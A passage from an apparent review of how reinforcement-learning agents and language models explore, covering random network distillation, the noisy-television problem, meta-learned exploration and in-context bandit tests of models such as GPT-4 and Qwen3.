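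Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, gave the agent something different to predict. Random network distillation, or RND, uses two networks that both look at the current screen. The target network has random weights that never change, so its output has no meaning but is always the same for the same screen. The predictor network learns to reproduce that output on the screens the agent visits. The agent's reward at each step is

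game reward + ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖²

The predictor becomes accurate on familiar screens and stays inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so the second term rewards novelty. This reward doesn't require predicting what will happen next, which may be impossible.

The researchers tested RND on six Atari games in which rewards are rare. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the best known of them, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. Most of the agents trained on nearly two billion frames, or about a year of continuous play.

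| Game | No bonus | Bonus for prediction error | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In 2018, RND became the first method to beat the average human score on *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal data. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. However, its exploration bonus made little difference on *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and no agent found any reward on *Pitfall!*.

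The bonus also failed to produce long-term plans. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish the level, an agent must save two keys for the last two doors and pass up the immediate reward for opening easier ones. RND agents rarely did this, because the novelty bonus they could expect from saving the keys was too small to make up for the points they would lose.

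### The noisy television

The prediction-error agent scored poorly in *Montezuma's Revenge* because it spent its time going back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat some actions at random, so an agent in a doorway couldn't predict which room it would see next. Each crossing produced another prediction error, which earned the agent another reward.

Researchers call this the noisy television problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing random static and keeps watching because the next picture is always unpredictable. Burda and colleagues built a version of it in their study of curiosity. Their agents had to find a goal at the far end of a nine-room maze. They never found it without a curiosity reward, but with one they usually learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television that changed channel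 at random whenever the agent pressed a button, the agents learned far more slowly, though some still learned to reach the goal.

Rewarding improvement avoids the trap in principle, because static can't be learned, but improvement is hard to measure accurately. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested several rewards on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while those in the other half showed a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well each agent's world model predicted the learnable half.

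| What earned a reward | Final error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, applied to the patterns | 6.84 |
| Visiting the least-visited cells | 5.59 |
| Improvement after one learning step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| RND, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Error above an estimated noise level | 1.86 |

RND gave no protection when applied to the patterns, because every burst of static is a new picture and so counts as novel. It worked better when applied to the agent's position, which involves no randomness.

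Rewarding improvement was far better than rewarding error, but still worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang measured improvement from a single observation, which is unreliable when observations are noisy. A world model also fits a random pattern slightly better just after training on it, although this doesn't help with the next pattern. Schmidhuber's program used a learned estimate of reliability, so this result doesn't count directly against it. Moving at random was also unusually effective because the grid had no walls.

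The most successful method compared the current error with an estimate of the error that would remain after training:

reward = current prediction error − estimated unavoidable error

A separate network learned the second quantity. It only had to learn how hard each cell was to predict, which is easier than learning what the cell would show. Its estimates for the random half came within 5 per cent of the true noise level by step 400, long before the world model had learned the other half.

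The known remedies for this old problem all have weaknesses. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reviews several of them. An agent can ignore whatever its actions don't affect, which makes an ordinary television uninteresting, but this fails if the agent has a remote control. Counting visits to each state is impractical in large environments, where few states recur exactly. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) proposes working out after each event which part of it was noise and rewarding the agent only for the rest. Bhaskara and Wang have so far tested their own method only on the grid, and say they don't know how it would perform in richer environments.

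### Distraction and novelty seeking in people

People seem harder to trap with pure noise than a program that seeks prediction errors is. The students left random games sooner than learnable ones, and their boredom increased the longer they played. A feed of short videos is a more tempting kind of noise, because each video differs from the last and the viewer keeps being surprised after the feed has stopped teaching anything useful. It also resembles the television with a remote control, because the viewer produces each surprise by scrolling. The comparison is partial, since people also enjoy videos for other reasons.

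Rewarding improvement would discourage endless scrolling but could encourage another human failing, giving up too soon. Beginners often improve quickly, then slow down as they get better. A person who cared only about their rate of improvement might take up one hobby after another and drop each as soon as progress slowed, perhaps just as the skill was becoming useful. They would also be as happy to memorise licence plates as to learn a language, if they improved equally fast at both.

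The model of Agrawal and colleagues doesn't have this flaw. In it, information has value only if it improves later choices, and the reward from using a skill counts as well as the benefit of learning more. These quantities are hard to calculate in a complicated world, but a program can measure surprise or improvement immediately. Intrinsic rewards are therefore a substitute for the value of information, and can differ from it.

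RND agents, for example, often spent their time on dangerous stunts, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull, once they had collected all the points they knew how to get. The researchers suggest that these moments stayed novel because they were hard to reach and so rare in the agents' experience. The agents were only collecting a bonus that their designers had added for novelty, although a person who did the same might look like a thrill-seeker.

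The designer also has to decide how much to reward novelty relative to the task. In one set of Atari experiments, Burda and colleagues gave the curiosity reward a hundredth of the game reward's weight, and didn't tune that ratio. A fixed weight can't be right throughout a game, because information becomes less useful as the end approaches.

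## How agents learn to explore from reward alone

An RND agent explores because its designers reward it for novelty, but an agent trained by meta-reinforcement learning can learn to explore without that reward. If it does, that is because exploring earned it more total reward on the many related tasks it met in training.

### How the training works

In *RL^2*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory that it updates at every step.

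1. Draw a task at random from a family of tasks, such as a bandit with new success rates or a maze with a new layout.
2. Let the agent act in it for several episodes, each a fresh attempt from the start. At every step the agent receives its last action and the reward for it, along with what it now observes. Its memory carries over from one episode to the next.
3. Add up the rewards from all the episodes, and adjust the network's weights so that the choices made in high-scoring runs become more likely.
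4. Clear the memory, draw a new task and repeat.

The agent therefore learns in two ways. Its weights change slowly over thousands of tasks and come to reflect what the tasks have in common, while its memory changes at every step and holds what the agent has found out about the current task. After training, researchers freeze the weights, so the agent's memory holds everything it learns about a new task.

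The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that maximising reward over several episodes creates an implicit need to explore early. Training can produce this early exploration in the two-arm game described earlier, if the game lasts long enough for testing the new arm to increase total reward. An untrained network chooses almost at random, so in some games it tries the new arm and stays with it after a success. Those games score higher on average, so training makes the network more likely to test the new arm and act on the result.

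Agents can learn to explore from reward alone only under several conditions. The tasks must differ, or the agent could learn one right answer and never need to look for another. They must also have enough in common for a way of searching to carry over, as the recurring conditions did for the *Pseudomonas* bacteria. Each task must last long enough for the agent to gain more from the information than it gave up to get it. The agent has to remember what it found, and training has to credit an early choice with rewards that come later. Finally, the network must happen to explore and benefit from it before training can strengthen that behaviour.

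Researchers usually help with that last step. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, added an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the network's choices varied, so their training did reward exploration to some extent. But in their bandit experiments they reduced the bonus to zero by the end of training, and a bonus for variety doesn't teach an agent which unknown option to try or when to stop trying.

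### The first demonstrations

Duan and colleagues compared their agent with standard bandit rules on problems with randomly drawn success rates. The table gives the average total reward for some of their settings. The greedy rule always pulls the arm with the highest estimated success rate.

| Arms | Pulls | Trained agent | Gittins index | Thompson sampling | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
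| 5 | 100 | 78.7 | 78.3 | 74.7 | 74.8 |
| 50 | 100 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 64.5 | 78.0 |
| 50 | 500 | 438.9 | 463.7 | 427.2 | 402.8 |

The agent could match or slightly beat the Gittins index because the index is optimal only for endless games with discounted rewards, and the researchers had to approximate it. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the agent fell well behind. To find out why, the researchers trained the same kind of network to copy the index's choices, and it did as well as the index. So the network could carry out a better strategy than the one it had learned from reward.

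A learned strategy can also explore less than a standard one. In random worlds with ten states, the agent beat every specialised method when it had 10 episodes, scoring 156 against 150 for the best of them. With 100 episodes, it scored lower than the best specialised method, 1,914 against 1,974. Duan and colleagues think it did well on the short tasks because it started exploiting sooner, when there was no time to learn the whole world.

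The agent also had to find a target twice in mazes, seeing only images of what was in front of it. It needed 52 steps on average in the first episode and 39 in the second, so it was using what it had learned. Occasionally it forgot where the target was and searched again. Training results depended heavily on the network's random starting weights.

Wang and colleagues report the clearest case of an agent giving up immediate reward for information. Their game had 11 arms and lasted five pulls. One of the ten ordinary arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1, and the arm that gave 5 changed from game to game. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount revealed which arm gave 5. On the first pull, an ordinary arm gave 1.4 on average and the eleventh arm only 0.55.

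The trained agent pulled the informative arm once and then the winner four times, for an average total of 20.55. A player who tries the ordinary arms one by one, as Thompson sampling did, expects only 11. The agent gave up immediate expected reward on its first pull, so this is exploration in the strict sense. No one had programmed the strategy, and the entropy bonus can't explain it, since the agent chose the same arm first every time.

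Without past rewards in its input, the network did no better than chance on the bandit tasks. Its strategies also depended on the tasks it had trained on. Agents trained on pairs of arms whose success rates always added to 1 learned that a failure on one arm suggests a higher success rate on the other, and they did worse than other agents when the arms were independent. In another experiment, success rates changed quickly in some games and slowly in others. The agent gave more weight to recent results in the fast-changing games, although it could tell the two kinds apart only by the rewards it received.

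Training was less reliable on a harder task, in which the agent saw two unfamiliar images and had to find out which one earned a reward. A successful agent chose correctly from the second attempt on, whichever image it had tried first. Even with the best settings and the better of two network designs, only 43 per cent of training runs produced a successful agent.

### How close agents come to the best possible strategy

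A Bayes-optimal agent knows how often each kind of task occurs and earns the highest average reward possible with that knowledge. Theorists had argued that meta-reinforcement learning should produce such agents if training runs to completion, because training maximises an estimate of that average.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested whether trained agents learn the best strategy on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks, each 20 steps long. They chose tasks simple enough for them to calculate that strategy. The trained agents' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from it, and separate training runs differed early on but produced nearly the same behaviour by the end.

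Mikulik and colleagues also looked inside the networks. In a bandit whose arms either succeed or fail, an ideal player needs to remember only how many times each arm has succeeded and failed. The researchers could translate a trained agent's memory into the ideal player's and accurately predict the agent's behaviour from the result. Translating in the other direction worked less well. They suspect that the networks also stored details an ideal player would discard, such as the order of successes and failures.

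This result applies when the network can represent the best strategy and training reaches it. Mikulik and colleagues note that either condition may fail on more complex tasks, as the second did for Duan and colleagues with 50 arms. A Bayes-optimal agent is also optimal only for the mix of tasks it trained on. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) adds that such agents maximise average reward without regard to risk, and that they treat the uncertainty in new situations as if it were known. People tend to be more cautious when they know they lack knowledge, which can help when mistakes are dangerous.

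On the last pull of a game of known length, a Bayes-optimal agent takes the arm that looks best, but the same kind of training can produce the opposite behaviour. Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, trained agents to identify the best arm of a bandit within a fixed number of pulls. The agents were not rewarded for the outcomes of individual pulls. Their only reward came at the end, and it was higher the more strongly the evidence favoured one answer. This gives an agent a reason to explore on every pull, including the last.

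### Testing the conditions one at a time

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed that exploration emerges from a purely greedy objective under three conditions: tasks recur, the agent remembers, and training credits actions for rewards in later episodes. They then removed each condition in turn.

Their agent was a small language model, Llama 3.2, which they retrained to estimate the value of each action. It always took the action with the highest estimate. After every episode, a new task replaced the old one with a fixed probability, so the researchers could set how long tasks lasted on average. They scaled the scores so that choosing at random gives 0 and knowing the best action from the start gives 1. These are the results for a three-armed bandit.

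| Average episodes per task | Trained agent | Thompson sampling | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.147 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.083 |

The researchers varied memory by changing how many tokens of recent history the model could see. Tokens are the units in which a language model reads its input, and here they recorded actions, observations and rewards. The researchers also ran tests in Frozen Lake, a gridworld where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes and earns more reward for getting there quickly.

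| Memory in tokens | Bandit | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

The agent needs a longer memory in the gridworld because episodes there take more steps. In the bandit, the agent did better with 256 tokens than with 1,024, so more memory doesn't always help.

In the third condition, training ignored all rewards after the current episode. Surprisingly, this hardly changed the bandit score, though it lowered the gridworld score from 0.670 to 0.408.

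Rentschler and Roberts explain the bandit result by what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. A network that predicts only the next reward would normally predict its average. They suggest that a language model's predictions also vary with the details of a long, messy history, much as if each were drawn at random from a range of plausible values. Choosing the highest prediction would then work like Thompson sampling. In support, they found that the agent's choices varied widely at first and became more consistent with experience. They acknowledge that they have no theory to establish the mechanism.

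Greedy play is a simpler possible explanation. Suppose a greedy player starts with an estimate of 0.5 for each of three arms. If the first arm fails, its estimate drops to 1/3, so the player switches to another arm, which now looks better. The player learns about several arms without giving up expected reward, so by the definition used here it isn't exploring. In the experiments by Duan and colleagues, the greedy rule did better than Thompson sampling over 10 pulls and about as well over 100 pulls of five arms. Rentschler and Roberts did not include a purely greedy rule in their comparison, so beating Thompson sampling doesn't show that their agent was seeking information.

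Their main measure was total reward, which also makes the other two tests harder to interpret. Thompson sampling follows the same rule however long a task lasts, yet its score fell from 0.614 to −0.066 as tasks got shorter. A falling score can therefore mean that exploring no longer increased reward, even if the agent explored as much as before. An agent that forgets its results will also score badly, whether or not it explores.

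The researchers also supplied a good deal of randomness themselves. All the training data came from randomly chosen actions, so the agent never had to discover the value of an untried action itself. Before each test, the researchers filled its memory with more random experience. Differences in that experience may partly explain the early variety in the agent's choices. This explanation is compatible with pseudo-Thompson sampling but not with a deliberate search for information.

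The gridworld gives better evidence, because counting later episodes raised the score by more than the margin of error, as one would expect if the agent had learned to put in effort now for a benefit later. The results of ten recorded trials in one gridworld are more mixed. In the first three episodes the agent spent 85 per cent of its time on the starting square and the one next to it, and it never reached the goal. It later moved around more widely, almost stopped falling into holes and sometimes reached the goal. In some trials it never found the goal, while in others it found one early by chance and stopped looking. It also wasted many moves walking into walls.

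### Scoring the best of several tries

Changing how rewards count towards the objective can also produce varied behaviour. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) observe that exploring is pointless for an agent that gets only one attempt. Their objective, ReMax, scores a policy by the best of M hypothetical actions drawn independently from it.

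One of their examples has two actions. Action A pays 1 and B pays nothing with probability 0.75, and otherwise B pays 1 and A pays nothing. The agent doesn't know which case it is in. If it chooses A with probability p and gets two tries, it fails only when both tries are wrong, so its expected score is

1 − 0.75(1 − p)² − 0.25p²

Always choosing A scores 0.75, because a second try at the same action adds nothing. The score peaks at 0.8125 when p = 0.75. With more tries, the best policy becomes more evenly mixed.

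| Tries (M) | Best probability of choosing A | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 57% | 0.97 |

The agent learns to vary its choices only if it is uncertain about the rewards. If it knows that A gives a reward of 1, its score is 1 − (1 − p)^M, which is highest when it always chooses A (p = 1). A larger M then only makes it learn this more slowly.

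ReMax also favours options with a small chance of a very high reward. Suppose a safe action is always worth 2, while a risky one turns out to be worth 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The risky action is worth half as much on average, so an agent that maximises average reward never takes it. With two tries, the best ReMax policy takes it 31 per cent of the time. This makes sense if the agent can keep the better result, but could be harmful if every result counts.

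In larger problems, an agent usually can't return to the same situation. Nishimori and colleagues therefore replace real retries with the agent's changing estimates of each action's value. They also make M an adjustable setting that need not be a whole number. On four simplified Atari games, the method did best with M between 1.2 and 1.4, and beat PPO, a standard training method, even when PPO had an entropy or RND bonus. On Craftax, a large survival game, it reached 11.9 per cent of the maximum reward, compared with 9.3 per cent for PPO alone and 11.7 per cent for PPO with an entropy bonus.

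The researchers acknowledge that the agents' behaviour in these games looked more like random variation than a planned search for information. ReMax kept the agents from settling on one action too soon, but there is no sign that they learned to give up immediate reward for information, the way Wang's agent did with its first pull.

### When training produces a habit instead

An agent with a memory and a long series of tasks can still learn not to explore. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) asked when this is the best strategy. They used a bandit with one arm that always gives a reward of 0 and another whose average reward changes from task to task. Across tasks, that average follows a bell curve centred on −1, so the uncertain arm is usually the worse choice.

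Suppose a single pull is enough to reveal the uncertain arm's average. That pull lowers expected reward by 1, and it helps only if the average is above 0. If the standard deviation across tasks is 2, the agent makes up this loss, on average, after about 3 more pulls. If it is 1, this takes about 12 pulls, and if it is 0.5, about 236. An agent with 100 pulls should therefore test the arm if the standard deviation is 1 or 2, but not if tasks are so alike that it is only 0.5.

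Noise has a similar effect. If each pull gives only a rough idea of the arm's average reward, the agent needs many pulls to learn anything useful, and may then have too little time left to benefit. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that a fixed habit can be best if learning takes too long, even where adapting would be very valuable. They suggest that this may help explain why animals do some things by instinct and learn others.

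The two researchers trained 400 networks on different combinations of variety and noise, and the networks behaved much as the theory predicted. Some learned to test the uncertain arm, while others always took the safe one, even in tasks where the uncertain arm was better. Longer lifetimes made learning worthwhile in more cases.

The change from one behaviour to the other was abrupt. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks in conditions near the boundary, on the side where exploring was slightly better. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, but some explored and learned while others never tried the uncertain arm. The two strategies scored almost equally well there, and anything in between scored worse, so training could get stuck on either. Well away from the boundary, all the networks adopted similar strategies.

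They found the same dependence on lifetime in a gridworld with three kinds of object. A small reward was always in the same place, a medium one could be in any of five places and a large one in any of eleven. Agents trained on short lifetimes walked straight to the small reward every time. Agents trained on longer lifetimes searched for the medium reward, and those trained on still longer ones searched for the large reward. The agents that searched had also learned to switch to the small reward when they had too little time left to reach a better one.

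But the agents' strategies were tuned to the lifetime they had in training, and they did worse with much more or much less time. An agent trained on short tasks doesn't necessarily start exploring when it gets a long one, even though exploring would now earn it more reward. Lange and Sprekeler see this as a problem for robots, because training a robot to adapt quickly, so that it doesn't damage itself, also pushes it towards exploring too little.

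### When training finds no reward to learn from

Learning to explore is most difficult where rewards are hard to find, which is also where exploration matters most. If an agent must choose correctly among four options 12 times in a row to reach a reward, moving at random succeeds about once in 17 million attempts. Nearly all its runs score zero, so training can't reinforce one way of searching over another.

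One solution is to give the agent easier things to find first. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) built a system that sets its own goals in gridworlds with several rooms. One network searches for states that are hard to reach, and another predicts how often the main agent would reach them after some practice. The system then picks goals with a predicted failure rate between 10 and 90 per cent. Like Schmidhuber's reward for improvement, this avoids both what the agent has already mastered and what it can't yet learn.

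The agent is not told its goal. It has several episodes to find the goal and earns a reward only when it reaches it, so it has to learn how to search. When Pappalardo tested it on new tasks, it reached more than twice as many goals within 20 episodes as an agent moving at random. It also improved with practice on a task, without any change to its weights. In two of the three sets of tasks, however, it earned no reward on 60 per cent of the tasks.

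The designer still has to decide what counts as a goal. In one version, a goal was the number of each kind of object in the world, and in another it was the exact arrangement of the whole grid, including the agent's position. On a task that involved unlocking a door and picking up an object, agents averaged 0.68 after training on object counts and 0.00 after training on arrangements. In a large empty room, where the agent only had to reach the right place, they averaged 0.23 with object counts and 0.53 with arrangements, although results there varied widely between training runs.

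## How language models explore when tested

The agents in the previous section learned to explore on tasks much like the ones researchers later tested them on. A language model instead learns mainly by predicting text that people have written, and developers then train it further to answer questions and solve problems. It may or may not explore when it faces an unfamiliar choice.

The simplest test is a bandit problem written out in words. The prompt describes a row of buttons that pay out with unknown probabilities, gives the number of presses allowed, and lists every press so far with its result. The model names a button, a program draws the result and adds it to the list, and the model chooses again. The model's weights stay fixed, so it can learn about the buttons only from the prompt. Researchers call exploration under these conditions in-context exploration.

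A model can fail by settling early on a poor button and never returning to the best one. Playing for longer doesn't help, because the model gets no new evidence about a button it doesn't press. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by pressing all the buttons about equally often, so that it collects plenty of evidence but doesn't use it.

### The first tests

*Can large language models explore in-context?* reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, all from 2023. In the main version of the test, one of five buttons paid out 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 40 per cent, and each run lasted 100 presses.

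The researchers made 32 prompts by varying five features. The task was to press buttons or choose adverts for a website, and the prompt either did or didn't suggest balancing exploration and exploitation. It gave the past results as a full list or as a summary with each option's average. The model answered with a single option or a probability for each, either at once or after writing out its reasoning.

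For comparison, the researchers ran the greedy rule, starting with one press of each button. If the best button fails on its first press and another succeeds, the greedy player never presses the best button again, because its average stays at 0 and the other's stays above 0. The chance of such a start is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 35 per cent, and other unlucky runs can also leave the player stuck on a worse button.

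The table shows the greedy rule, two standard bandit rules and three of the GPT-4 settings. The last column is five times the share of presses that went to the least-used button, so 1 means every button was pressed equally often.

| Player | Runs that never pressed the best button in the second half | Evenness |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 48% | 0.05 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 |
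| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with probabilities | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4, hint to explore, summary and written reasoning | 0% | 0.33 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 failed about as often as the greedy rule. When it answered with probabilities, it avoided that failure but spread its presses too evenly, and it didn't narrow them down in longer runs. Only the setting in the last row worked for any of the three models, and it also needed a reminder at the end of every prompt to reason before answering. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4, and Llama 2 did worse still.

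Measuring only total reward would have missed most of this. In runs of 100 presses, GPT-4's median reward with the basic prompt was higher than UCB's, because in its lucky runs it found the best button at once and stayed there. In runs of 500 presses, it settled early more than 60 per cent of the time, and its average reward fell well behind UCB's.

Single choices are also a poor guide to exploration, because the same rule can seem to explore a lot or a little depending on the presses that came before. The researchers gave histories of 30 button presses to GPT-3.5 and the standard rules, and asked each for the next press. UCB chose the least-used button in 46 per cent of the histories produced by random pressing, but in only 9 per cent of those produced by UCB itself.

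The summary of past results left GPT-4 with less to work out itself. In a follow-up with 200 presses per run and 40 runs for each format, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the run in 3 per cent of runs with the summary and 12 per cent with the full list. In a more complicated task, where an agent tries each option only a few times, averages are of little use and someone has to decide what to summarise.

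These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models are more than three years old, and the researchers could afford to run most GPT-4 prompts only ten times.

### How much depends on the instructions

In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) compared two prompts that differed by only a few words. They told the model to maximise its total reward either by "pulling the arm with the highest probability of success" or by "finding out which arm" had the highest probability. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 on bandits with three or five arms and randomly drawn success rates.

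With the first wording, the models often settled early on a poor arm. The second wording made them explore much more efficiently, and GPT-4 had the lowest regret of the four. In two-armed games, GPT-4 did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling when the success rates were at least 40 percentage points apart, but did worse than both when the difference was 20 points.

The two instructions require the same behaviour, since an agent can't reliably pull the best arm without finding out which arm is best. An agent that had learned to explore as a means to reward wouldn't need the second instruction.

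The researchers also placed the models in a gridworld of 25 squares. When the reward's position was known, the models reached it with few wasted moves. When the position was hidden and changed every episode, they kept returning to squares they had already searched. Telling them to consult their record of visited squares helped but didn't solve the problem.

A model can also score low on a complicated task because it can't carry out its plans, which limits what it discovers even if it knows where to look. Sasso and colleagues gave GPT-4o screens from seven Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it recognised that it should fetch the key, but it couldn't time its jumps and scored 0. The researchers call this a "knowing-doing gap". RND agents, which had no understanding of keys but a great deal of practice, did far better.

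### Choosing evidence and using it

A score on a bandit task combines two skills, choosing what to try and drawing the right conclusion from the results. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated them with a four-button game. One button shows red 90 per cent of the time, and the other three show red or green equally often. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, then says which one is biased, and is scored only on that answer.

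Some buttons are unavailable in each round. The best plan is always to press the available button most likely to be the biased one. At the start each has a 25 per cent chance. If the player presses A and sees red, Bayes' rule raises A's chance to

0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5 per cent

so the player should press A again. A green result lowers A's chance to about 6 per cent, and the player should move to another button.

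The researchers compared 46 people, who played 100 games each, with language models under 36 sets of conditions. A perfect player would succeed in 67.8 per cent of games. People averaged about 61 per cent, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini.

To explain the shortfall, the researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have succeeded with the evidence each player had collected. The gap between that rate and 67.8 per cent measures poor sampling, and the gap between that rate and the player's actual success rate measures poor inference.

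Eight models took the test with both brief reasoning and extended reasoning, in which they wrote at length before answering. Extended reasoning reduced their losses from poor inference by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but their losses from poor sampling by only 3.0 points. With extended reasoning, several models drew conclusions at least as well as people. But every model lost more than people did through poor sampling, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one condition.

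Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. With extended reasoning, the button it pressed late in a 15-round game had a 61 per cent chance of being the biased one, and its final answer had an 80 per cent chance. Too little reasoning about sampling doesn't seem to explain why it lags behind answering. One open model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of reasoning on sampling and 2,000 to 5,000 on its final answer, but the reasoning improved its sampling less than its answers.

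Players lose no reward by pressing a button in this game, so the experiment measures how well they choose evidence, not whether they would give up reward to get it. Within that limit, it suggests that better reasoning doesn't automatically bring equally good exploration.

### When the options have names

A bandit rule such as UCB chooses between arms using only their past results, whereas a language model also receives their names as input. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested whether names affect exploration, using three options worth 75, 50 and 25 points. In the main comparison, each option gave the same reward every time, so trying each one once would reveal all the rewards.

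The names were random strings, ranks such as "Highest" and "Lowest", words of praise or disgust, or realistic descriptions, such as fields called "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" in a farming task. The researchers gave the best-sounding name to the best option in some games and to the worst in others.

They tested Qwen3-32B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, giving each model a summary of past results in the prompt. The table shows regret in a clothing recommendation task, on a scale where 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst. UCB's regret was 0.15.

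| Names | Qwen3 | OLMo 3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, helpful | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, misleading | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Realistic, helpful | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Realistic, misleading | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Praise or disgust, helpful | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Praise or disgust, misleading | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

When the options were named with random strings, Qwen3 and Gemini did about as well as UCB. When the names were ranks, Qwen3 and OLMo mostly chose the option called "Highest" and ignored the others. This worked almost perfectly when the name was accurate but very badly when it wasn't, with OLMo's score of 1.00 meaning that it took the worst option every time. Gemini usually tried every option quickly, but realistic names misled it in the clothing task, which was more complicated because the prompt also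 described the customer and the climate. Austin and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely more on names as tasks get harder.

Trusting a name is reasonable at first, but checking it risks few points. Suppose a player has n choices left and believes that the names are either accurate or exactly reversed. Trying "Lowest" once loses 50 points if the names are accurate and gains 50 on each remaining choice if they are reversed. Trying it is worthwhile if the chance of reversal is above 1/(n + 1), which is about 5 per cent with 20 choices left. A model that never checks is acting as if the names were almost certainly accurate.

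Warning the models that names might mislead increased exploration slightly, and adding the words "Make sure to explore" increased it greatly. Both changes usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and raised it when the names were helpful, but the size of the effect varied widely between models and tasks.

The models also explored more when rewards were negative. Options worth −25, −50 and −75 pose the same problem, since the gaps between them are unchanged, but the models tried more of them. In a separate experiment, the researchers forced the first choice and set its reward between −2 and 2. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to switch if the reward was below zero, while Gemini showed the effect only when the clothing task used realistic names.

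Austin and colleagues think the models expect a familiar reward scale in which negative numbers mean failure. If so, some of this switching may be greedy play rather than exploration. A player who always picks the option that looks best, and assumes untried options are worth about zero, will leave an option worth −25 and stay with one worth 75.

The experiment had only ten runs per condition, and Austin and colleagues say that firm statistical claims need more. The models date from 2025 and 2026 but are small or inexpensive, and leading models may be harder to mislead.

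### What human text could supply

Models that learn from human text can pick up descriptions of exploring, such as textbook explanations of bandit rules and advice in manuals to test one thing at a time. The researchers who tested GPT-4 suggested that a hint might prompt the model to use this knowledge. They thought a task about adverts might do the same, because websites use bandit rules to choose what to show.

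The effect of instructions fits this idea. In all three bandit studies, models explored more, or better, under some prompts that encouraged exploration. They had evidently learned something about how to explore, but didn't always recognise when a task called for it. Wang's agent in the previous section showed the reverse pattern, giving up reward for information on its first pull without any instruction, though it couldn't have explained why. The evidence for this reading is indirect, however, because a model that obeys "Make sure to explore" may only be following an order to try everything, which doesn't require it to judge whether doing so is worthwhile.

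Text also gives models assumptions about which options are good, and these usually help. A farmer doesn't need to sow a desert to learn that grassland is better. In the clothing task, all three models had less regret than UCB, which has to try every option, when the options had accurate, realistic names. The advantage should grow with the number of options, since testing thousands one at a time is impractical.

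The drawback appears when the best option sounds unpromising, because a model that skips it gets no result that could correct that impression. The adults in the block experiment made a similar mistake, which the preschoolers avoided by trying every kind of block.

### Unfamiliar games

None of these bandit studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The best recent evidence about those models comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. The games take place on a grid of coloured squares and come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what each control does, what the rules are and what counts as winning. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

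The games contain no helpful names, and knowledge of existing games helps only a little. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so every experiment counts against the player. A good player uses a few moves to find out how the game works, then stops experimenting and applies what it has learned.

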